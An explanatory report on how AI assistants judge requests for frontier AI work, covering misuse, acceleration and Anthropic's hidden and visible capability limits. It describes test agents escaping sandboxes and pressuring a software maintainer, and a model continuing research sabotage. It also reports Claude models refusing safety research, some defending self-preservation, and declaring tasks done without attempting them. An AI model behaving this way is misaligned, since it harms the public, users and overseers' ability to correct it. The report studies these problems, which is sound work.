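# How an AI assistant could judge whether frontier AI work is safe to help with

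## What is the assistant being asked to judge?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions, writes code and carries out long computer tasks with little supervision. People who develop AI systems use assistants for much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that, as of May, the company's assistant, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Some AI development work could lead to serious harm, and often the assistant itself has to decide whether to help with it. It has the user's request, perhaps some files, and sometimes a safety plan, which is the user's account of what could go wrong in a project, how the team will prevent it, and what would make the team stop work.

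Frontier AI work is work that builds, improves, tests or studies AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do. It sets no threshold for their size or the computing power used to build them, because the boundary moves as the technology advances.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a sequence of stages. Developers collect and clean data, then pretrain a model on enormous quantities of it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. After training the model further for particular uses, they connect it to tools, release it and monitor its behaviour. At every stage people think up experiments, write code, run it and interpret the results, and up close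 most of this looks like ordinary programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts safety research as part of this activity, along with research that makes systems more capable.

### How frontier AI work can do harm

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a finished system helps people do damage that they could not have done alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this harmful capability uplift. They measure it by dividing how well people perform a harmful task with the model by how well they perform it with search engines and other ordinary tools, so a ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as grounds for the closest scrutiny. In the June 2026 system card (a public report on a model's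 tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and chose to treat it as though it would.

A system can also act against its developers' intentions even when no user means harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models the company was testing got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for a worse case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The July break-in doesn't meet their definition, because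 OpenAI stopped it, but it makes the February judgement look less certain.

Work that speeds up AI development can also let it outpace safeguards, even if no particular system misbehaves. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, call this problem adaptation lag. Developers may lack the time to test new protections before capabilities jump again, and governments may not notice a threat early enough to act. Chan and colleagues suggest one reason safety research may fall behind, which is that safety is harder to measure. A benchmark score shows whether a capability has improved, but when a model hides its misbehaviour, it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. They don't call acceleration bad on balance, because it would also bring forward AI's benefits and perhaps some defences.

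Acceleration is the most disputed of these dangers. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing frontier development. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine, and points out that the company had filed for a stock-market listing only days before. But doubts about Anthropic's motives don't refute the argument that acceleration could do harm. This harm is hard for an assistant to judge because no single request contributes much to it. Fixing one bug might bring one team's model forward by a day. If acceleration does damage, it does so through thousands of such days, so a reviewer who looks at requests one at a time will not see it.

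### Four requests

Four invented requests, all close to work that people really do, show what the problem looks like from the assistant's side.

- (A) An unnamed start-up wants help debugging its large-scale pretraining code.
- (B) A university group wants to train a small model to deceive, so that it can test detectors on it.
- (C) A company team wants an agent loop (AI programs working on their own in repeated cycles) that proposes, runs and adopts training improvements with no human approval.
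- (D) An evaluator wants to test a model's hacking ability on a system connected to the internet.

An assistant could take a shortcut and sort these tasks by label. Debugging pretraining code and automating training improvements are "capabilities" work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Testing lie detectors and measuring hacking ability are "safety" work, which looks for dangers or reduces them. By these labels, the assistant should help with B and D and be wary of A and C.

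The first concern is the hacking test in request D, because a very similar test has already gone wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had never told them to leave outsiders alone.

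*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another case, at the testing firm Irregular, where a misconfiguration created an internet connection that nobody had intended. The testers had told the model it was offline. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Both organisations were doing safety work by any definition. The danger came from network settings, unclear instructions and, at AISI, the lack of monitoring designed to watch the runs live. An assistant can't learn about any of these problems from the word "safety" in a request.

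Request B has the opposite problem, because it sounds sinister but much of it is routine. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Its researchers fine-tuned two mid-sized Qwen models (trained them further on a narrow task) to produce 13 deceptive versions. One type dodged or reframed requests that might increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes. Each version reasoned about its hidden habit in its written working, then denied the habit when asked directly. The researchers made the models deceptive on purpose, because developing a lie detector requires models that are known to lie. A modest change to the plan could alter the risk. The researchers describe training such models directly against the detectors as an important next step. If that worked, it would produce a better test but also a method for lying undetected.

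Other writers have noticed that safety methods can also increase risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine-grained control over an AI system's behaviour may lower the risk of the system acting on its own but raise the risk of somebody using it to cause a catastrophe. It asks that technical papers on alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) include a short assessment of dual-use risk. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) gives a similar warning but opposes halting alignment research. The safety label is also sometimes wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", where people present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

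Labelling work as capabilities research doesn't settle whether it is safe to help with either. Anthropic's automated filters restrict pretraining pipelines, among other topics, but the start-up in request A may want only mundane help. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, where an engineer would have needed two or three days. Fixing the same fault for an unnamed start-up would take the same reasoning and perhaps the same line of code. Who ends up with the model, how they will test it and whether they can stop others from stealing it would differ, and an assistant can't see any of this in a crash log.

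The agent loop in request C could belong under either heading, depending on its goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on a safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, although humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A similar loop with the goal of faster training would be capabilities work.

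So the lack of human approval matters more to the judgment than the purpose of the loop. Clymer and colleagues cite a red line that a group of international scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They admit that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Someone who clicks "accept" on two hundred changes a day has approved them only nominally, but the team in request C doesn't propose even that much.

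### How often is a flag right?

A reviewer of such requests, whether a person or a program, can block or flag acceptable work, which is a false positive, or let dangerous work through, which is a false negative. The number of each depends on the reviewer's skill and on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are dangerous.

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous requests but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are dangerous, and the reviewer catches 95 of them. The reviewer also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests, so only about 4.5% of the 2,093 flags are correct. If 1 request in 20 were dangerous, about 71% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct.

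| Per 100,000 requests | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 5,000 |
| Caught | 95 | 4,750 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 5 | 250 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.5% | 71% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*). When dangerous requests are rare, this share depends mainly on *w*. In the first column, catching every dangerous request would raise it only from 4.5% to 4.8%, while cutting *w* from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

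At the lower base rate, a flag is a better reason to ask a question than to refuse. It raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to 4.5%, but the request is still very probably fine. A reviewer who refused every flagged request would turn away 21 legitimate requests for each dangerous one.

A ratio of 21 to 1 may or may not be acceptable. Vaccaro and colleagues, writing about studies that test models for dangerous uplift, hold that a false negative is worse than a false alarm, and 21 to 1 is easily justified if a miss would mean a catastrophe. It is harder to justify when the person refused was trying to build a lie detector, because that refusal itself harms safety. The numbers are only illustrative, and the real base rate presumably differs a good deal between a public chat service and a research team's private tool. The arithmetic also treats each request as either dangerous or not, but the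 hacking test in request D is far more dangerous on an open network than on a closed one.

### Why compare with biology?

Biologists have long faced this kind of judgement. Much of their work is dual-use research, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine maker or an attacker. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) notes that the US government has regulated biological research for decades and has delegated much of the reviewing to local bodies. These include biosafety committees, which review work with engineered or hazardous biological material at their own institutions.

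These reviewers work largely from written plans. Under US policies on dual-use research, scientists are asked whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, so they have to forecast the results of work that nobody has done yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that reviewers of biological research that uses AI also assess its intended uses, safer alternatives and safeguards before it begins, and review it further as it goes on. An assistant reading a safety plan is in much the same position. Biology also has a long record of what reviewers ask for and where they go wrong, which AI does not yet have.

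The main limit of the comparison is that a committee knows who the applicant is. Its members can call the laboratory, look up earlier work and ask colleagues, and the applicant has a job and a reputation to lose. The assistant that receives request A knows only what an unnamed start-up chose to type. It also can't confirm that request B comes from a university group, as the message claims.

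## What have AI companies told their assistants to do about frontier AI work?

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that set out how each company's models should behave. Both ask the model to use judgement about each request. In June 2026, however, Anthropic used automated systems to restrict help with frontier AI work based on the topic of a request, and at first it hid the systems' effects from users.

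### The published instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, though a few models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text directly in training and prefers reasoning from principles over following rigid rules. A short list of hard constraints, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons, applies whatever the user says.

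Outside those constraints, Claude has to weigh benefits against harms. It usually can't check who is asking, so Anthropic tells it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. That depends on how many of them would misuse the answer and how much harm they could do. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others carry so little risk of serious harm that it can help even if most senders have bad intentions. Claude should also give some weight to a user's stated reasons, while remembering that people invent jobs and credentials to get around refusals.

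One passage of the constitution covers a case similar to request B, in which a university group wants to train a deceptive model. If someone asks Claude for training data that could produce a harmful model, Claude may help, ask for clarification or decline, but it must not pretend to help and then corrupt the data. More generally, when Claude refuses a request, it doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should never pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work.

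The hard constraints can be difficult to reconcile with the call for judgement. When Anthropic collected Mythos 5's proposed edits to the constitution, it found that 43% of the time the model added an exception for legitimate security work, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. Other models did so between 3% and 35% of the time. Mythos 5 proposed keeping the absolute ban on cyberweapons and leaving security testing to Claude's ordinary judgement about harm. The hacking test in request D is on the boundary between the two.

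OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier revision, promised users freedom to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, with guardrails against real harm. OpenAI's position on unverified claims is similar to Anthropic's. What users say about themselves may be false, but it can still change the likely purpose of a request, and the model should be more careful as the possible harm grows. These general principles don't specify what a good safety plan for an AI project would look like, so the assistant has to work that out itself.

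### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The launch post listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A less capable model would answer requests in these areas, and the user would see a notice. A fourth restriction, which worked differently, appeared only in the 319-page system card.

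Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. Anthropic had introduced "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, and AI chip design.

Fable would still answer such requests, but less well, and it would not tell the user. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of methods. The company could alter the prompt before the model processed it, or apply steering vectors, which are adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of its weights (the numbers that determine its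 output).

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 30 in every 100,000 requests, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). We can't use this figure to work out how often the limit would have been applied correctly, because it doesn't separate out the requests from people who were really building frontier models.

Anthropic's stated reason for the limit was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development, a remark quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. In the system card, Anthropic repeated a concern from its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude might help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company said it was still uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already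 banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, but an automated limit would also apply to people who ignore those terms.

Anthropic also counted the limit as a protection against Claude itself. In the system card, it considers what could happen if a Claude model quietly undermined research at another company. The damage would be greatest at a developer of frontier models, where Anthropic can monitor Claude much less closely than it can internally. Making Fable less useful for this work would give such developers less reason to rely on it.

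### Why hide a limit?

Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it ended it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker rewords a blocked request, checks whether it is blocked again, and repeats this until a version gets through. A visible safeguard therefore takes time to build, because it has to withstand many rewordings. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt. Hiding the safeguard meant that Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and release Fable sooner, with very few false positives.

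This is a real advantage, but it would apply even more strongly to biological weapons and hacking, where Anthropic had used visible fallbacks from the start. The main benefit of secrecy seems to have been saving time.

Critics responded within hours, and Goldman found that they came from camps that often disagree. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called the covert withdrawal of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought it strengthened the suspicion that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep for itself the help it denied to others. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist, wrote that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their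 work. Anthropic had described a narrower limit than that, but users had no way to check whether the company kept to it.

Hidden limits especially harm research. A team can find another tool if an assistant refuses to help with an experiment, but if the assistant provides subtly worse training code, the team may run the experiment, get a poor result and conclude that the idea doesn't work. A group testing a new safety method couldn't distinguish that result from a real failure of the method. It also wouldn't know to complain, so Anthropic would lose the reports that help it find false positives.

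The developers Anthropic most wanted to slow down were probably the best placed to notice the limit, because a large company can run the same task through several models and compare the results. But an outsider who has never seen Fable at full strength on this kind of work might not recognise a weakened answer. A rival might have missed the limit for a while, and a university group would have taken longer to notice it.

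The system Anthropic built around Claude also fitted badly with Claude's constitution. The constitution tells Claude not to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work, but the system had the same effect on users, who could be deceived without Claude choosing to deceive them.

### The visible replacement

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and published a revised system card on 11 June. Under the new policy, a classifier (a smaller automated system) checks requests for frontier model development. Requests it flags go to a less capable model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.8.

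In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback happens automatically, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a blocked request and a reason for the refusal, unless they have set up another model to take over. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, reports that the reason carries the label "frontier_llm", and that Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger it.

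Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the revised card, Anthropic admitted that it had put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and promised to improve precision later. It accepted a higher share of harmless requests wrongly flagged (*w* in the earlier arithmetic) in return for flags that people can see and dispute.

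That seems a good tradeoff if users lose little from each false positive. One test in the system card gives some idea of the loss by measuring how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, made training about 70 times faster on average. Opus 4.8 made it about 33 times faster, typically stopping after one round of follow-up improvements.

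Training a small model is very different from frontier pretraining, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Judging by them, a flagged user probably loses about half of the speed-up, and what remains is still considerable. Anthropic treats a speed-up of more than 4 times on this test as equal to four to eight hours of human work. The fallback is an annoyance for a university group flagged by mistake, and it would not stop a determined developer of frontier models.

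Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, and that the affected copies showed apparent distress. The company then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and internal activity, and the version it launched did not increase them. It also interviewed Claude models about the plans. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by the launch. The model preferred the visible fallback to the hidden limit, though it still expressed some concerns.

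How much weight these interviews deserve is unclear, since Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic not to take its self-reports at face value. The prototypes' failures matter even if models can't suffer, because Anthropic's first attempts to make the model somewhat worse in one field disrupted its reasoning. A company that secretly degrades a model may do more damage than it intends, and its users won't be able to report the damage.

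### Limits set in training

Anthropic built a limit into Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 themselves. It announced both models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). In a passage that Breunig quotes, the company says that during training it held back the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Examples include improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. In these areas the new models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5, although they are more capable in general.

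Anthropic said it had made sure the changes did not affect the related skills of agentic coding (programming in which the model works through long tasks on its own), hardware development and traditional machine learning research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It also promised not to alter these abilities while the model is in use. Requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, still visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 5.

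By then, there was more evidence for the worry about acceleration. In June, Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites this estimate and disputes Anthropic's decision that its models had still not crossed its threshold for automated research.

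A limit set in training applies to everyone. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks for cybersecurity or biomedical work. But Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, so neither passing those checks nor having an excellent safety plan would restore skills that were limited in training.

Users also aren't told when they run into such a limit. Anthropic announced the limit at launch, so it isn't secret in the way the June limit was meant to be. But someone who receives a mediocre kernel can't tell whether the limit, a hard problem or an ordinary mistake caused it.

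| Limit | What happens to a request | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Fable answers with reduced ability | Nothing at the time; the system card describes the limit |
| Fable 5 after the reversal | A less capable model answers, or the request is blocked | A notice or a reason every time |
| Fable 5.2 | The model answers without the skills that training held back; a few topics go to Opus 5 | A general announcement at launch; a notice only for fallbacks |

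### Accusations of sabotage

On 24 November, about two weeks after Fable 5.2 launched, a post on X prompted a wave of claims that Claude was deliberately damaging people's machine learning projects. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) that Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur and former Anthropic contractor, started the claims. Users alleged that Claude would describe one method in a project's documentation but use a different one in the training code, and would admit this only under heavy questioning. Deccan Chronicle reports in *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research.

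Cornelißen describes one of the more concrete cases, in which a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two models from his own project. Claude had supervised one through 24,000 steps of training, and Google's Gemini Neon had trained the other for only 4,000. He presented the comparison as evidence against Claude. He then had Gemini audit his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

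None of this proves sabotage. A single pair of training runs can't distinguish deliberate damage from a bad choice of settings, and the auditor was a competitor's model whose findings also needed checking. The confessions are even weaker evidence. Breunig observes that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even after making a good decision. When he wrote on 27 November, he had seen screenshots and second-hand reports, but no complete logs and no experiment that others could repeat.

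Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied for the company on X during the night before 28 November. According to Cornelißen's summary, Arbus said that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that the mistakes Claude makes, which other agents may find, are not sabotage. He said some of the alarm came from screenshots of the outdated June system card. He thought many of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude sets rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. He wrote that the problem was not specific to machine learning and also appeared in Opus 5.5, which had not had the training changes.

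Users can partly test this explanation. Arbus advised them to ask Claude to list the rules it had made during a task, and to delete any unnecessary ones. If the strange behaviour then stops, overcaution is more likely to be the cause. He also asked people to send in their session IDs. These would help Anthropic investigate, but outsiders would still depend on the accused company to report what it found.

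Breunig has a related explanation that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. Developers build models to take initiative, so the models make many decisions without asking. During his unusual experiments, Claude would take an offhand remark as an instruction and silently change several variables in the next run. He largely fixed this by writing instructions on scientific method that required the model to change only one variable at a time. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and reports the same failure in models with their guardrails removed. If models from several companies make the same mistakes, a secret Anthropic policy is a poor explanation for them.

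Two other pieces of evidence point to weak performance. Breunig mentions AI development benchmarks on which Fable 5.2 does worse than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, roughly as one would expect after Anthropic held back those skills. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the 5.2 system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. But giving up is different from secretly writing bad code, and the percentage doesn't show why the model stopped.

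Xinya Du tried a more controlled comparison to test the sabotage accusations. According to 虎嗅网, the gap shrank to 7% and was no longer statistically significant after Du corrected the experiment. The model had also written about a quarter more code, which is hard to reconcile with a simple refusal to make an effort. These results weaken the case for large-scale sabotage but don't rule out a small effect.

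The suspicion had some basis, however. In June, Anthropic had reported a test by AISI that started Mythos 5 partway through a task, with steps towards compromising research already in the record. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had supplied the first steps. The test shows that a model may continue sabotage that appears to be under way, but not that it would start sabotage unprompted on a customer's project.

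The evidence fits clumsy decisions and an announced limit on skills better than it fits deliberate sabotage. Cornelißen fairly points out that Anthropic can't rule out that its training limit affects work users consider ordinary machine learning. Many of these users would probably have blamed a bug if the company hadn't secretly weakened Fable's answers on AI development only five months earlier.

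### A test of topic

All of Anthropic's limits depend on what the work is about. The classifier checks whether a request concerns frontier model development, and the training limit applies to a set of skills that Anthropic picked in advance. Neither depends on the user's safety plan.

An automated system can check the topic of every request in a fraction of the time it would take to assess a project, and it can treat everyone alike. A dishonest user also gains nothing from writing a persuasive but fictional safety plan if nobody reads it. To get past a topic rule, the user has to disguise the task itself, which is harder when the work requires recognisable code for training across thousands of chips.

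A topic rule also makes sense for a company that wants to slow a whole category of AI work, because the harm from acceleration builds up over many requests that each look trivial.

Of the four requests described earlier, such a rule could hinder A and let through most of C, although C is the more worrying of the two. Request A, the start-up's pretraining bug, falls within the rule's topic even if the start-up has strong security and a careful plan for testing its model. Much of the code for request C, the agent loop with no human approval, would be ordinary agentic programming, which Anthropic deliberately left unrestricted in Fable 5.2. If the team asked for the loop one component at a time, it might never mention pretraining.

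Some safety research has the same problem as request A. A group removing dangerous biological information from a model's training data has to work on a pretraining pipeline. A topic-based classifier may flag the group for the same code it would flag in a project with no safeguards.

Anthropic's rule also doesn't match the company's reason for having it. The company was worried about developers who build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. A user could at least offer evidence about a developer's safeguards in a safety plan, but Section 1.5 of the system card, where Anthropic explains the restriction, provides no way for such evidence to change the outcome. Developers get the same fallback whether they have excellent safeguards or none.

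## How often do assistants turn away legitimate AI safety research?

When the university group in request B asks for help training a small model to deceive, the assistant may decline, or a classifier may intercept the request before the assistant answers. Tests with safety research requests have mostly measured how often the assistant itself declines. In late 2025, two of Anthropic's models often refused such work outright. By the summer of 2026, the models tested almost never refused outright, but they still gave only partial help in roughly 7% to 18% of tasks.

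### The first AISI tests

UK AISI came across refusals while testing whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* gave the first results in November 2025, for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The full study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), came out the following April and also covered OpenAI's GPT-5. It found no sabotage by any of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research at all.

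A second model simulated the tested model's user and the output of every tool, following a written scenario. The tested model's instructions described it as an internal version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, working at Anthropic. To make this convincing, the researchers studied the requests that the real Claude Code sends and copied its tools.

Each scenario combined four settings:

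- the motivation, meaning the behaviour that the research was supposed to change or monitor
- the activity, such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for live traffic
- whether the research would alter the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user

Some motivations were relevant to safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less prone to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened. Others were routine, such as improving a model's maths or fixing its tool-use errors.

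The researchers changed one setting at a time and found that the motivation was the main cause of refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused safety-relevant work much more often than routine work, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less of both. The overall refusal rate was the same whether a model was asked to help alter itself or another model.

These results don't measure what share of real safety research the models would have refused. The researchers chose the safety-relevant motivations because earlier conversations with the two models suggested these topics would provoke unusual behaviour. They had also told the simulated user to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a routine task into a dubious one. For example, a request to improve a model's maths became a request to make the model solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Without the instruction to look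 for misalignment, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

The refusal rate also depends on how one counts refusals. After a refusal, the simulated user could rewind the conversation and try another approach. If a model refuses the first attempt and complies with the second, the run counts as a refusal when measuring whether the model ever refused, as compliance when measuring only the last attempt, and as half a refusal when averaging across attempts. Souly and colleagues kept these three measures separate, but a refusal rate quoted without its counting rule could be any of them.

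The problem also occurred outside simulations, in two incidents during AISI's own work. One researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing the study's scenarios. The model refused on the grounds that the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models under test would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

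### Were the refusals mistakes?

The models gave three main reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the direction of the research, for example by saying that self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping, or that models should be free to blow the whistle when they think it is right. Sometimes they said that an AI system should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. Sometimes they said the task was too broad because it would directly change training data or models already in use. In those cases they might offer recommendations but decline to make the change.

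The worries about approval are reasonable and fit the red line that international scientists proposed in 2024. A model that won't edit its own training data without approval is staying within that line. Its refusal is a false positive if somebody had already approved the edit, and the model could have asked whether anyone had.

The objection to the research direction is harder to defend. A model that refuses to help reduce self-preservation is protecting a trait that safety researchers have good reason to study and perhaps remove, and the refusal isn't based on a risk that the experiment could hurt anyone. An assistant that consistently refused such work would influence which safety research gets done, in favour of models' own autonomy.

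The reasons models give for refusing may not be the real ones, either. Models cited their involvement in their own training, yet they refused just as often overall when the research concerned a different model. They may have had other objections in those cases or suspected that the other model would replace them, or the stated reason may have had little to do with the decision. An assistant may therefore still refuse after a user rewrites a request to meet its stated objection.

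The models also reversed some of their decisions easily. The early Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less often when it could reason before answering. In its written reasoning, it sometimes leaned towards refusing, then decided that it was overthinking the implications. Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern. When working alone, both models often declared a task finished without attempting it. An automated message then told them to continue, and after two or three of these messages they sometimes reconsidered and did the work. The messages contained no new information about the research, so either the first judgement or the second was poorly founded.

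### Fewer refusals, some unfinished work

UK AISI's April 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, enlarged the test to 297 scenarios and required each model to carry out a whole task without human help. It covered four newer Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused. The comparison with the first study isn't exact, because the scenarios had changed, but a fall from frequent refusals to almost none probably reflects a real change in the models.

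A model can also withhold help without refusing outright. AISI counted these partial refusals in later tests, which Anthropic reported in its system cards for Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. The partial refusals presumably resemble the cases in the first study where a model gave advice but wouldn't make the change itself.

| Model | Partial refusals, June card | Partial refusals, July card |
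|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Mythos Preview | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 15.5% | 9.4% |
| Opus 5 | not tested | 11.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 18.1% |

Neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 refused any task completely. In June, Mythos 5 seemed about twice as willing to help as Mythos Preview, but in July the two were about equal. One model's result changed from 14.6% to 7.7% between rounds of testing, so a gap of a few points between two models doesn't mean much. The July tests also ran without external classifiers, so they show only what the model itself declined to do.

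Anthropic ran a simpler test of its own for the June card. It sent models single requests for help with code that had a clear use in AI safety, and counted the refusals. Mythos 5 refused less often than any model the company had tested before. Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than every older model.

This is the best direct evidence that the extra safeguards do little to hinder safety researchers, but the test was easy because each request was short and had an obvious purpose. Much real safety research looks like request B or worse. Counting refusals would also have missed a hidden limit like the one Anthropic first put on Fable 5. Neither the July card for Opus 5 nor the September card for Fable 5.1 has a section on this test, so we can't follow the trend through the summer.

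There is much less evidence about other companies' models. GPT-5 rarely refused in AISI's first study, and a small experiment on a single phrase included two of Google's Gemini models.

### Does it help to say what the work is for?

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes an experiment on requests to rewrite harmful questions. Its author was building a set of harmless prompts to match HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used to test models. Each model received a harmful question with its context and had to rewrite it as a safe one of the same length and technical level. The author gave 100 of these items to four models, three times each, and compared refusals with and without the words "for AI safety research".

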